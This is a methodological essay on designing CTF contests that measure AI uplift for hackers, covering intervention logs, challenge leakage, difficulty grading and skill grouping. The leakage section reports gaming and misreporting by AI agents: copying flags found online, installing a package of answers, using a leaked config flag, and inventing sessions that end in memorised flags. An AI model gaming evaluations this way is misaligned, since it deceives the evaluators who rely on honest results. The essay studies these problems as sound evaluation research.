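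The same account describes a "Human-in-the-Loop" phase, in which the operator worked "more interactively" with the coding tool Cursor and solved five more challenges. These statements are compatible if "manual" means working without AI. Under CSAW's rules, however, the interactive phase would not have counted as autonomous, and urging a stalled agent to try something else might not have counted as autonomous either. The operator has published most of the records but lists two solves as having no trace, and CSAW would have given no credit for those.

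The account shows that one team under "human oversight" worked in several ways, some involving much more human help than others, though nothing in it suggests that the operator broke NeuroGrid's rules. A person who restarts a run gives the agent another chance, and a person who tells it to keep trying may also reveal that a solution exists. Neither action requires any knowledge of hacking. In an interactive session, the person may contribute ideas that the agent would never have had.

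General scales of autonomy don't describe the human's contribution in enough detail. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels, in which AI serves as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) sorts conversations by how much control the person kept, from none to continuous involvement. Either scale could summarise a session, but a single label can't show whether the person gave one decisive hint or approved 50 harmless commands. The second scale's middle category also describes an equal partnership as "outperforming either alone", which nobody can establish without also testing the person and the AI separately.

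A narrow rule for the operator avoids much of this uncertainty. *STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) ran an agent 180 times on 15 challenges, for at most an hour each time. About every ten minutes, the operator interrupted the model and sent only the word "Continue". The operator gave no hints. Any person or program could follow this rule, so differences in operators' skill would hardly affect the results. RAND's follow-up came close to this, since its operators stepped in only when a process hung.

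### A log of interventions

For arms in which people may do more than send "Continue", the organiser should have every team keep a log of what they do. Seven kinds of entry would cover the cases described here:

| Entry | What the person does | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Allows a command that the agent has proposed | Nothing, unless the person would have refused a bad one |
| Restart | Stops a run and begins again with the same instructions | Another attempt |
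| Encouragement | Tells the agent to continue, without mentioning the challenge | More effort, and perhaps a sign that a solution exists |
| Repair | Fixes a hung process, or supplies a missing program or file | A working setup |
| Hint | Suggests a fact, tool or approach | Human knowledge |
| Correction | Tells the agent that a result or direction is wrong | Human judgement |
| Manual solve | Completes a step, or the whole challenge, without the agent | Human labour |

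If an entry fits several rows, the team should choose the lowest of them. "Keep going" is encouragement when the operator sends it every ten minutes. "Stop guessing passwords and read the code" is a correction, even if its tone is encouraging. Refusing to approve a command also counts as a correction.

Each log entry needs the time, the challenge, the person's name and the exact message. Software should record as much of this as possible, because people's descriptions of their own behaviour are unreliable, as the William & Mary volunteers' predictions showed. The organiser also has to record commands that people run in their own windows, or manual solves will go unnoticed. Two people who don't know the results should independently classify a sample of the entries and report how often they agree.

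The organiser should test the recording before the contest. Hugglestone and colleagues ran their agent in a desktop program that did not save individual tool calls, so they could not measure how often the agent issued faulty commands. They could not repeat the runs because the supplier had since withdrawn the model. They suggest placing a small program between the agent and its tools to record every call and response. They also discarded a few runs in which the agent had read notes left by an earlier run. A restart should therefore begin on a clean machine, unless the rules allow agents to keep their notes.

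The log records what people did, but it can't show how much they helped. Teams are likely to give more hints on harder challenges, so challenges with many hints may have a lower solve rate even if every hint was useful. The number of entries doesn't measure help either, since one good hint can matter more than 50 approvals.

### Separating the agent's contribution from the people's

To measure what people add, the organiser needs arms that differ in what people may do. The solve rates in this example are hypothetical:

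| Arm | What people may do | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | Anything except use AI | 30% |
| Agent, single run | Start the agent once | 40% |
| Agent, fixed operator rule | Restart it or send "Continue" on a schedule | 50% |
| Agent with advisers | Also make repairs and give hints and corrections | 60% |
| Full team | Anything, including solving by hand | 65% |

The full team scores 35 points higher than the human-only team, which is the uplift from AI, and 25 points higher than an agent that runs once. Of those 25 points, ten come from restarts and persistence, which a script could supply, ten from the advisers' help, and five from people doing some of the work themselves. Without the fixed-rule arm, the organiser might credit all 25 to human expertise.

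People and agents can each solve many of the same challenges alone, so removing either one lowers the team's score by less than what that one would score alone. The 35 and 25 points are therefore not shares of the team's 65%.

All the arms with an agent must use the same model, harness, tools and budget. The organiser should randomly assign participants to the human-only, adviser and full-team arms. The two agent arms are easy to add because they need no contestants, but each must be run repeatedly. In the experiment by Hugglestone and colleagues, identical conditions produced different outcomes on five of the 15 challenges. The same system had won a four-hour student contest in November 2025 by 215 points to 205, a margin that another run could easily have reversed.

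An organiser with few participants can drop the adviser arm, since dividing people among more arms makes every estimate less precise. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends reporting results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI, with confidence intervals. For a contest, the fixed-rule agent is the most useful version of AI alone, because it shows what the agent can do without help from a skilled person.

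The William & Mary study included an informal test of this kind. Tang and colleagues asked the developers of the proprietary agent to retry the five challenges it had failed, with people watching and stepping in. They solved two of them, which raised the score from 4,900 to 5,700 points, enough for first place.

One was a reverse engineering challenge with a graphical program, which the agent could not open because its machine had no display. The agent spent its budget trying to fix this. A person told it to analyse the program's code instead, supplied a list of common passwords that a firewall had blocked, and later suggested that it look at more of the code. In the proposed log, these would count as, in order, a correction, a repair and a hint.

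People probably made the difference there, because the agent would have met the same obstacles on another attempt with the same machine. But the rerun also gave the agent more time on challenges it had already failed. Some of the help only made up for a poor setup, since contestants with ordinary laptops already had a display. A fairer test would give the agent a display and the password list, then let it retry all five challenges alone with the same extra time and money.

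## Which challenges should be set, and how should difficulty be graded?

One of the 17 challenges was a graphical program that the William & Mary agent could not open. With the same teams and the same model, AI will look weak if an organiser sets ten challenges like that one and strong if the organiser sets ten short ciphers. Organisers can skew the result this way without meaning to, so they should choose challenges by a plan written in advance.

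### How the mix can reverse the result

Suppose AI-augmented teams do well on ciphers but lose hours on interactive websites, because their agent keeps getting logged out. The solve rates here are invented:

| Teams | Ciphers | Interactive web | Contest with 15 ciphers, 5 web | Contest with 5 ciphers, 15 web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-augmented | 60% | 30% | 52.5% | 37.5% |
| Human-only | 35% | 45% | 37.5% | 42.5% |

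The AI-augmented teams win the first contest by 15 points and lose the second by 5, although their skill is the same in both. They would tie with the human-only teams if ciphers made up 37.5% of the challenges.

The right mix of challenge categories depends on the study's purpose. A study of attacks on company websites needs mostly web challenges, while a study of general skill might weight all categories equally. The organiser should fix the weights before the contest and publish the results for each category, so that readers can apply their own weights.

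A challenge's category is a poor guide to whether it suits AI. Tang and colleagues found cryptography and forensics easier for agents than for human teams. But in *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) ran agents with older models in five live contests in 2025 and found that the agents persistently struggled with both categories. The studies used different models, harnesses and challenges, and even within forensics, a challenge can involve one corrupted file or gigabytes of disk image.

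The organiser should plan how many challenges let players read the source code and how many make them probe a running system from outside. Hack The Box's *Human Competition (Capture The Flag) Isn't Dead* (2026) describes the second kind as significantly harder for AI. Physical tasks can exclude agents altogether. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top team at the contest Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The other three involved a file of about eight gigabytes handed out physically by the organisers, a video game on a real console, and manipulating the organisers in person.

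Some common ways of making a challenge harder hinder people more than they hinder AI. Macaulay and colleagues, who run a university's contest programme, advise against removing source code or scrambling a program, because this spoils the challenge for people and barely slows a model. They advise against very large programs for the same reason, since a model reads them much faster than a person does. If they are right, an organiser who builds the hard tier this way will widen the gap in AI's favour. Their evidence is contest experience and three interviews, so their claim is worth checking in a pilot.

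Every challenge should also be solvable with the tools each arm has. Otherwise, the contest will measure the harness, as Cyber Apocalypse did with Palisade's agents. A challenge that requires a graphical program can stay if operating the program is part of the skill under study, but the agent needs a display.

When each step in a challenge depends on the one before, the gap between AI-augmented and human-only teams can be enlarged or hidden. Suppose an attack chain has five steps, and a team that reaches a step completes it 80% of the time without AI and 90% of the time with it. About 33% of human-only teams finish the chain, compared with 59% of AI-augmented teams, so a 10-point advantage on each step becomes a 26-point advantage over the whole chain. But if AI doesn't help with the first step and hardly anyone gets past it, the contest can't be used to measure AI's help with the other four.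 Almost nobody completed RAND's harder chains, so their finishing rates had this weakness.

The organiser can put a flag at each step and, after a fixed time, give stuck teams in both arms what they need to continue. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (2026) similarly awards partial credit, scoring agents by the share of checkpoints they reach. Flags avoid the risk of having language models judge the checkpoints. In that paper, agreement between the automatic marking and human raters ranged from −0.33, which is worse than chance, to 0.72, depending on which models did the marking.

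### Challenge leakage

Challenge leakage is prior exposure of a challenge or its solution, in training data or online. Players often publish write-ups of their solutions after a contest, and a model may learn from them in training or an agent may find them while working. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that an agent can look up a solution even if the challenge is newer than the model.

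Lee and colleagues tested the same agents on live contests and on a public collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. The agents solved 14.4% of the old challenges and 6.3% of the new ones. Lee and colleagues caution that they can't tell how much of this gap is due to leakage and how much to difficulty, because they had only a rough difficulty rating for each contest as a whole.

Their second experiment gives more direct evidence. When they added web search to one agent, its solve rate on the old challenges rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 of them by copying a flag. In one case, the agent installed a package that contained the answers to the entire collection.

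They also told the agent that had no web search to rely only on its own reasoning, and its solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. This is weaker evidence of leakage because the instruction may also have discouraged the agent from using legitimate knowledge.

CAISI found much less cheating in its own logs for Cybench, a benchmark built from past contests. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, report that agents used online answers to solve challenges in at least 0.3% of those logs. Lee and colleagues had told their agent to start with a web search, which probably explains much of the difference. CAISI also discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally included in a configuration file.

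Leakage usually helps the AI arm more. A person remembers a few of the write-ups they have read, while a model may have trained on thousands, and an agent can search for every challenge within minutes. Suppose the true solve rates are 40% with AI and 30% without, but on leaked challenges the rates are 90% and 50%. If a quarter of the challenges have leaked, the measured gap grows from 10 points to 17.5. The bias can go the other way, for example if veterans on the human-only teams have already played a retired challenge and the AI teams work offline with a model that never saw it.

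Knowing a general technique is different from knowing the answer to one challenge. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a model that gained 13.1 percentage points on three benchmarks after training on write-ups. That gain should count to the extent that the model learned techniques it could use on a new target, because those techniques are part of what AI offers an attacker. However, the survey warns that some such gains may reflect familiarity with the contest format. An organiser should therefore avoid new challenges that only change the names and numbers in an old one.

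The safest course is to write new challenges and keep them private until the contest starts. Pilot testers should promise not to share them, and the organiser should test models only under terms that forbid the supplier to train on the inputs. Several checks can then find leaks, though each has gaps:

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search the web for distinctive names, phrases and code | Public copies and write-ups | Private copies |
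| Give a model only the title and description, and ask for the flag | A memorised answer | Knowledge that helps only when the model sees the files |
| Put a canary, a unique random string, in the files and test whether later models can complete it | Files that entered training data | Write-ups that omit the string |
| Read the agents' logs | Answers looked up during the contest | Memorised steps that look like reasoning |

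The canary can't protect the first contest, but it helps if the organiser reruns the challenges with newer agents. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, describes a benchmark that uses canaries. It also reports that a model may invent a session with a target, including the target's replies, and end with a flag it memorised in training. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) argues that logs can show which solves an agent earned, whereas tests for memorised data can only assess a benchmark as a whole.

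Retired challenges are still useful for practice. One option is CTFTiny, a set of 50 challenges in five categories that *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (Shao, Rani and colleagues, 2026) introduced for quick tests. An organiser who can't afford new challenges can enter both arms in another group's live contest, with that group's permission. This keeps the challenges fresh, but the organiser can't control the mix of challenges.

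### Three ways to grade difficulty

The easiest way to grade difficulty is to ask an expert, often the challenge's author. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how an in-house specialist sorted challenges into high-school, collegiate and professional levels. Challenge authors know the solution, so they can easily underestimate how long others will take to find it.

Asking a language model to grade the challenges is no safer. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' difficulty grades with real results on a reading and writing test. All the models had trouble recognising hard questions, and GPT 5.4, an advanced model, tended to underestimate difficulty. The test did not cover hacking, but a model that finds most hacking challenges easy could underestimate their difficulty too.

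A second approach is to have human-only pilot teams try the challenges, and then to grade each challenge by its solve rate or solve time. A small pilot gives only a rough grade. If five of ten teams solve a challenge, the 95% confidence interval for its solve rate runs from about 24% to 76%. Solve times can also mislead, because they leave out everyone who gave up. Petrov and Volkov report that Hack The Box uses the median time from opening a challenge to submitting the flag. By that measure, a challenge that three experts solve in 30 minutes and everyone else abandons is easier than one that 300 players solve in an hour.

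The third approach places teams and challenges on one scale with a statistical model. The simplest is the Rasch model, which QuantDev, a research methods group at Penn State University, explains in a tutorial. If a team has ability θ and a challenge has difficulty b, the chance of a solve is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

A team whose ability equals a challenge's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance rises to 73% if the team's ability is one unit higher and falls to 27% if it is one unit lower.

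The model is useful when pilot teams try different challenges. Suppose strong teams try challenges 1 to 10 and weak teams try 8 to 17. Raw solve rates would make the later challenges look harder than they are. The model uses results on the three shared challenges to estimate how much weaker the second group is, and corrects for the difference. These estimates are unreliable with only a few teams, so for a small contest it is better to combine an expert's grades with human-only solve rates.

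The Stanford AIMS Lab teaches models similar to the Rasch model for measuring the ability of AI systems. The Rasch model assumes that every team finds the challenges difficult in the same order, which may not hold when some teams have AI. For example, 30% of human-only teams might solve a readable cipher and 30% might solve a graphical program, while 80% of AI-augmented teams solve the cipher and 35% solve the program. The two challenges would then belong in the same difficulty tier for human-only teams but in different tiers for AI-augmented teams.

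Human difficulty still predicts AI difficulty to some extent. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) tested models with questions drawn from challenge write-ups. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered nearly 80% of questions about challenges that were among the easiest in their contest and about 45% of questions about those among the hardest. This trend is an average, so many individual challenges may not follow it.

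A test question shows differential item functioning when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) recommends reviewing or revising such questions before an important exam. An organiser who did this whenever AI-augmented teams found a challenge unusually easy would remove part of the effect the contest is meant to measure. It is better to grade the difficulty tiers using human-only pilot runs and report how much AI helps in each tier.

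The organiser should fix the difficulty tiers before the contest. Suppose two challenges are equally hard, each with a long-run human-only solve rate of 20%, but by luck 10% of human-only teams solve one and 30% solve the other. If the organiser then labels the first "hard" and the second "easy", and 40% of AI-augmented teams solve each, AI appears to quadruple the solve rate on the hard challenge and raise it by only a third on the easy one. This difference arises only because the organiser used the same chance results to set the tiers and as the human-only baseline.

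### NeuroGrid's "difficulty ceiling"

Hack The Box reports that in NeuroGrid, AI-agent teams solved 42.6% of Very Easy challenges and 20.1% of Easy ones, while human-only teams solved 19.1% and 5.9%. The company also divided the AI-agent teams' solve rate on each challenge by the human-only teams' rate, then averaged these ratios by difficulty and by domain. The average ratio was 2.40 for Very Easy challenges, peaked at 3.89 for Medium and fell to 2.97 for Hard. Across the nine domains, it ranged from 1.68 in Forensics to 5.15 in Secure Coding.

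Hack The Box calls the fall in AI-augmented teams' lead from Medium to Hard a "difficulty ceiling" and attributes it to the creative reasoning that hard challenges demand, but the data don't establish this. Even whether the lead rose before that depends on the measure. From Very Easy to Easy, it shrank from 23.5 percentage points to 14.2 but grew as a ratio.

Each group also had few challenges. There were 36 challenges for 36 combinations of domain and tier (nine domains and four tiers). 0ca lists 35 of the challenges, and most combinations have exactly one. On this list, Secure Coding has two Medium challenges and no Hard one. If those two had the domain's average ratio of 5.15, the other Medium challenges averaged about 3.5, and more than a third of the fall from Medium to Hard came from the different mix of domains.

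One more solve by an AI team could have erased the fall from Medium to Hard. No AI team solved Mantra, a Hard binary-exploitation challenge, but the top human-only team did. If no other human-only team solved it, one solve among the 120 AI teams would have raised Mantra's ratio of solve rates from zero to about 8 (1/120 divided by 1/958). The average across the eight Hard challenges would then have risen from 2.97 to 3.97, above the Medium average.

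Teams also chose which challenges to attempt. The casual entrants on the human-only side probably tried only the easiest ones, which lowers that side's solve rate on the rest. An agent operator can try all 36, as 0ca did, but 0ca hesitated to spend money on the Hard ones because 0ca hadn't expected language models to solve them. A tier label can therefore change how hard teams try, and some of the AI side's failures may have come from its operators' caution.

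The best human-only team solved three challenges that no AI team solved. One was rated Medium, and two were binary exploitation, where 0ca suspects that poor debugging tools held agents back. Macaulay and colleagues report that models solved almost all the binary-exploitation challenges in the 2026 qualifying round of DiceCTF, a contest known for hard challenges of that type. The top 50 picoCTF teams also solved every hard challenge in spring 2026. NeuroGrid's results are consistent with a limit on what some AI teams could solve in November 2025, but that limit may have come from their tools, budgets or models.

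The domain results don't fit the creativity explanation well either. The company cites Coding and Reversing as creative domains with near-parity among elite teams, but the ratios it gives are 2.09 and 2.17, or about twice the solve rate. The smallest advantage was in Forensics. Each domain had about four challenges, so one badly matched challenge could produce such differences.

### A pilot procedure

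A pilot can catch most of these problems before the contest:

1. Write about twice as many challenges as the contest needs, spread across the planned categories and tiers.
2. Ask someone other than the author to solve each one with the machines and tools that each arm will use.
3. Run a private pilot with human-only and AI-augmented teams that resemble the contestants but will not compete.
4. Drop challenges that nearly all or nearly none solve in both arms. With ten pilot teams per arm, the cut-off could be at most one solve in each arm, or at least nine in each. Keep a challenge that only one arm can solve, because it may reveal a large effect.
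5. Keep some challenges above current agents' reach, to leave room for better models.
6. Retest with the newest model and a strong harness in the week before the contest. Replace challenges that have become too easy with reserves from the same category and tier, by a rule written beforehand.

The retest matters because organisers often underestimate agents. In *AI vs Human*, Palisade expected one agent to solve about half of the 20 challenges, but it solved 14. When Macaulay and colleagues asked the organisers of a beginners' contest about their AI policy, the organisers said language models weren't much help. The researchers' agent later solved 20 of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes. The retest also matters because the supplier may have changed a hosted model since the pilot, a risk that *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) points out.

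At least one expert should solve each challenge that is too hard for current agents. Hack The Box presents one hard challenge from a British financial-sector contest in April 2026 as the sort of problem on which a skilled person can still beat autonomous tools, but no person or tool solved it.

Organisers should never use the gap between the arms to decide which challenges to drop. Suppose AI adds 20 points on ten challenges and nothing on ten others, an average uplift of 10. Dropping the second ten as "uninformative" doubles the measured uplift to 20. This biases the result whether organisers see the gap in the pilot or in the contest itself.

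Dropping very easy and very hard challenges before the contest also raises the average gap between the arms, because AI has little room to help on those challenges. The organiser should report how many were dropped and limit the claim to challenges within these teams' range. If a challenge is found to be broken during the contest, someone who hasn't seen either arm's results should decide whether to remove it from both arms, and the organiser should publish the result with and without it.

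## How should teams be grouped by skill?

An organiser who has graded the challenges may also want to grade the teams, to learn whether AI helps beginners more than experts. Hack The Box tried to answer this with NeuroGrid's data. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, the company's briefing on the contest, compares the two sides among all active teams and then among those near the top of the final rankings:

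| Group | AI side's solve rate relative to the human-only side's | Career stage in the briefing |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | Early career |
| Top 25% | 2.84 times | Mid career |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | None given |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | Elite |

NeuroGrid's groups can't show whether AI's capability advantage "narrows as human expertise rises", as Hack The Box concludes in its 2026 brief. The groups are based on teams' results instead of their prior skill, and a ratio of solve rates tends to fall as those rates rise, even when AI helps every group equally. The conclusion may still be true, and RAND's trial, which sorted people into novices and technical participants beforehand, found limited evidence pointing the same way.

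### Groups formed from the final ranking

A team's final rank depends partly on whether it had AI. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* (Hirji and Fagerland, 2009) calls a group "proper" if it is based on traits that people had at the start of a medical trial, and "improper" if it is based on something that happened later. The paper repeats an earlier warning that a treatment "may influence classification to the subgroup".

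In one of their invented trials, a hundred heart patients receive a drug and a hundred receive a placebo. Half of each group starts with severe arrhythmia (an irregular heartbeat). The drug kills all 50 of the patients who started with arrhythmia, while 25 of the corresponding 50 die on the placebo. Among the survivors, 20% of those on the drug have severe arrhythmia, compared with 47% of those on the placebo. The drug therefore appears to treat arrhythmia, although the rate is lower only because the drug killed everyone who started with the condition.

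Comparing the top-ranked teams on each side can mislead in a similar way. Suppose each side of a contest has ten expert teams and 90 beginner teams. Without AI, experts solve 60% of the challenges and beginners solve 10%. AI raises the experts to 70% and does nothing for 80 of the beginner teams, but the other ten are very good at directing agents and reach 90%. The top 10% of the human-only side is then the ten expert teams, while the top 10% of the AI side is ten beginner teams. The gap between these two groups is 30 points, three times the 10 points that experts gained from AI.

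If the organiser had assigned the sides at random, comparing the two top groups would still show how much AI raises the best scores. But it would show how much the best people gain only if AI didn't change how the teams ranked. In *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, Desai, Pieper and Mahaffey (2014) likewise warn of a high risk of bias when researchers define groups after assignment.

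It is also unclear which ranking Hack The Box used. According to the briefing's methodology note, the company filtered both sides "by overall ranking percentile", which could mean a rank within each event or a rank in one combined table. Separate rankings seem more likely, since 0ca and the "Legendary Queue" write-up each report a place within one event. The top 5% would then be six AI teams and about 48 human-only teams, so each AI team would account for a sixth of its side's result.

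If AI and human-only teams were ranked in one table, the top 5% would be 54 high-scoring teams, with an unknown share from each group. A human-only team that solved 25 challenges would rank alongside an AI team that also solved 25 but would have solved only ten without AI. The two groups would have similar scores near the top no matter how much AI had helped.

The career labels fit the groups even less well. "Early career" covers every active team, including the one that solved all 36 challenges. A high rank also doesn't imply a long career. The player who wrote *The CTF scene is dead* won a 48-hour solo contest in two hours in the year he started university.

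The advice to give AI to mid-career staff first rests on another substitution. Hack The Box assumes that teams in the top 25% mostly attempt Medium challenges, then assigns them the all-team ratio for those challenges, 3.89. Their own ratio is 2.84, which is lower than the ratio for the whole field.

Press reports then treated rank as a measure of experience. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, describes the groups as a breakdown "by experience level". The "rookies" in the headline are lower-ranked AI teams, which the article reports were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams. Low rank does not show inexperience, because a team of veterans whose agent kept failing would also have ranked low.

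In the 2026 benchmark, 17 of the top 25 teams had agent accounts, and Help Net Security similarly infers that the people who "least needed help" brought the agents. But those ranks already include any help the agents gave.

### Why the ratio falls

The odds of a solve are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A team with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9. If AI multiplies the odds by six, they become 6 to 9, which is a 40% chance. For a team that starts at 50%, the odds go from 1 to 1 to 6 to 1, an 86% chance. The table applies the same sixfold effect to four groups:

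| Solve rate without AI | Solve rate with AI | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 9 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 40% | 30 | 4.0 |
| 50% | 86% | 36 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 96% | 16 | 1.2 |

If p is the solve rate without AI and k is the number by which AI multiplies the odds, the ratio is

k / (1 + (k − 1)p).

If AI multiplies every team's odds of success by k, the ratio of success rates with and without AI falls from nearly k for the weakest teams to nearly 1 for the strongest. When k is 6, AI adds more percentage points for teams that start at 50% than for those that start at 10%, although someone who saw only the ratios would conclude that AI stops helping as teams get better. In the Rasch model from the previous section, multiplying the odds by six is equivalent to adding about 1.8 units to every team's ability.

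The ratio also cannot exceed 1 divided by the human-only solve rate, because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If human-only teams solve more than 31%, a ratio of 3.2 is impossible, even if the AI teams solve everything. When human-only teams solve nothing, the ratio has a zero denominator. More than half of NeuroGrid's active human-only teams solved nothing, so the lower half of the human-only group has a solve rate of zero, and one solve by a low-ranked AI team would make the ratio infinite.

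Hack The Box has published ratios of solve rates for its ranking groups but not the rates themselves, so the ratios can't be converted exactly into odds. They can be converted roughly if the company ranked each side separately. The best AI team solved 32 challenges and 0ca's agent, in fifth place, solved about 30, so the top six AI teams probably averaged about 85%. Dividing that by the ratio of 1.69 gives a solve rate near 50% for the top human-only teams, which would make the AI teams' odds of solving a challenge nearly six times as high.

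Across all active teams, the briefing's figures imply average solve rates of about 20% for AI teams and 7% for human-only teams, which makes the AI teams' odds about three times as high. Teams that solved something averaged 27% and 16%, and the others count as zero. The conversion is inexact because the company averaged its ratios across challenges. But even if the top human-only teams averaged 60%, the top AI teams' odds would still be nearly four times as high. Measured in odds, AI's lead did not shrink towards the top of the ranking, so the reported convergence may come entirely from using a ratio of solve rates. This isn't evidence that experts gain more from AI, since the groups still come from the final ranking.

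### What real convergence would look like

A study could show real convergence between skill groups by measuring skill before the contest, assigning AI at random, and reporting each group's solve rates with and without AI. The skilled group's uplift should be smaller in both percentage points and odds. Suppose AI raises beginners' solve rate from 20% to 50% and experts' from 50% to 60%. The beginners gain 30 points and their odds quadruple, while the experts gain ten points and their odds rise by half, so the experts' lead shrinks from 30 points to ten.

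The challenges must also leave the experts room to improve. If the experts had risen from 90% to 97%, they would have gained only seven points, but their odds of success would have risen 3.6-fold, nearly as much as the beginners'. So small a gain in points might only mean that the challenges were too easy for experts. The organiser should therefore include challenges that experts often fail without AI, and ideally replicate the finding with a new set.

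### Measuring skill before the event

The best measure of skill is a short qualifying test without AI, which every member takes alone and under supervision before random assignment. The test uses challenges from the same categories as the contest. Ninety minutes is enough to tell a beginner from a professional, but a test this short favours quick players over persistent ones. Its scores are also noisy. Someone with an even chance of solving each of ten challenges will solve three or fewer about one time in six. Such errors put some people in the wrong group and make differences between groups harder to see, though random assignment still keeps the overall comparison fair. If teams compete for prizes within their skill group, members have a reason to do badly on the test, so the prizes should not depend on the group.

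Past contest results are free to collect and reflect many hours of play, but recent ones partly measure AI use. *ritsec 2026* reports a widespread view among players that nobody could place well in DiceCTF's 2026 qualifying round without some reliance on language models. *The CTF scene is dead* argues that an open contest's scoreboard is no longer a clean measure of human skill. Results from before 2023 are less affected by AI use but out of date, and newcomers have none. A team's rank also doesn't show which members earned it, or whether they are still on the team.

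A certificate proves that someone once passed an exam, which may have been multiple-choice or a day of practical hacking. The organiser should record which certificates each person holds and when they earned them, instead of counting them. People whose employers pay for exams will have more certificates, and a gifted student may have none.

Self-rating is the weakest measure of skill. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* warns that its survey respondents may have overstated their expertise, even though they answered anonymously. Beginners and experts also judge themselves by different standards. Questions about specific experience work better, such as "Have you solved a binary-exploitation challenge without AI or a published solution?"

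The qualifying score should decide the groups, and the other records can help place borderline cases and people who missed the test. The organiser has to fix the rule for combining the score and the records before the draw.

### Security skill and skill with AI

People who are good at hacking are not necessarily good at directing an AI. At William & Mary, volunteers with more AI experience did better with the chatbot, though they may have differed in other ways. Hack The Box writes that entry-level users can lack both the security knowledge to check an AI's output and the skill to direct it, but it has not published measures of either for NeuroGrid's teams. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to measure both security knowledge and skill with AI before assigning people to arms.

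A trial that measures only security skill can mistake the effect of AI experience for an effect of security skill. Suppose AI adds 30 points for people who are used to it and 10 for people who aren't, regardless of their security skill. If 80% of the students in a trial are used to AI but only 20% of the professionals are, the students gain 26 points on average and the professionals 14. AI would appear to help less as security skill rises, even though students and professionals with the same AI experience gain the same amount. This could easily happen, because many trials recruit students, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) expects college students to know AI systems already.

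A test of skill with AI should require little security knowledge, or it will measure the same thing as the qualifying test. Participants could direct the supplied agent to repair a small program, then find errors the organiser has planted in the agent's answers. Everyone should take this test before the draw, including people who will later compete without AI, so both arms get the same practice.

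Hack The Box scores people who supervise agents separately from the agents themselves, Help Net Security reports. A trial might use this score to group participants, but it would still need a test taken without AI, because judging an agent's attack also takes security knowledge.

### One rule for a team's score

People are tested individually, but the organiser assigns teams, so members' scores have to be combined into a team score. A simple average can be badly wrong. Imagine two teams of four in a contest with web and cryptography challenges. On one team, everybody scores 5 out of 10 in both categories. The other has two web specialists, who score 9 in web and 1 in cryptography, and two cryptographers, who score the reverse. Both teams average 5, but the specialists can divide up the challenges and will probably solve far more.

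A better rule for a Jeopardy contest is to take the best member's score in each category and average across the categories. The first team still gets 5, and the second gets 9. Hack The Box notes in its 2026 brief that a team can dominate several categories and still get stuck on one that no member covers. The rule doesn't account for how many people share the work, and a large team is more likely to include someone who tested well by luck. The organiser should therefore make teams equal in size or balance team size between the arms as well.

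To score a team's skill with AI, it makes sense to use the best member's score if one person will run the agent, or the average if each member will have a chatbot. The same rule must apply in both arms and cover the members registered when teams are randomly assigned. If a strong player doesn't turn up, the team keeps its score, since the player may have stayed away because of the team's assignment.

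### Assigning teams within skill groups

With few teams, a simple lottery can give one arm most of the strong ones. If eight of 40 teams are strong and the organiser draws 20 for each arm, there is nearly a one in four chance that one arm gets at least six of the strong teams. The organiser can prevent this by running a separate lottery in each skill group and sending half the group to each arm, so that each arm gets four strong teams. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this kind of assignment for trials with fewer than 500 participants.

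Dividing teams by two levels of security skill and two levels of skill with AI makes four groups, about as many as 40 teams can fill. With finer divisions, some groups would hold only one or two teams. Organizers could instead rank the teams by qualifying score, pair them off in order, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair uses AI, though a pair loses much of its value if one team withdraws.

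### Testing whether uplift differs

Researchers often test each group separately and, if only one result is significant, conclude that AI helps that group and not the other. Here is an invented trial with more beginners than experts, in which each team tries to complete one attack chain:

| Group | Completed without AI | Completed with AI | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
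| Beginners | 20 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 16 points | 4 to 28 |
| Experts | 25 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 14 points | −5 to 33 |

Only the beginners' uplift is statistically significant, but the two uplifts are almost the same. The experts' interval includes zero mainly because there were half as many experts as beginners. The right way to compare the groups is to subtract one uplift from the other, which gives a difference of two points, with an interval from about −21 to 25. The trial therefore provides no evidence that beginners gain more, but it can't rule out a large difference in either direction.

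Statisticians call this a test for interaction. Hirji and Fagerland say researchers should plan it beforehand and include every randomised participant. The plan must also state whether uplift will be measured in odds or percentage points. In the earlier example of a sixfold effect, teams starting at 10% and 50% have the same uplift in odds, but their uplifts in percentage points differ by six. Percentage points suit a manager who wants to know how many more tasks staff will complete, while odds help check whether ceiling or floor effects explain the difference. Instead of grouping teams, an organiser can also use the qualifying score itself and estimate how uplift changes with each extra point scored. This keeps more information but usually assumes that each extra point changes uplift by the same amount.

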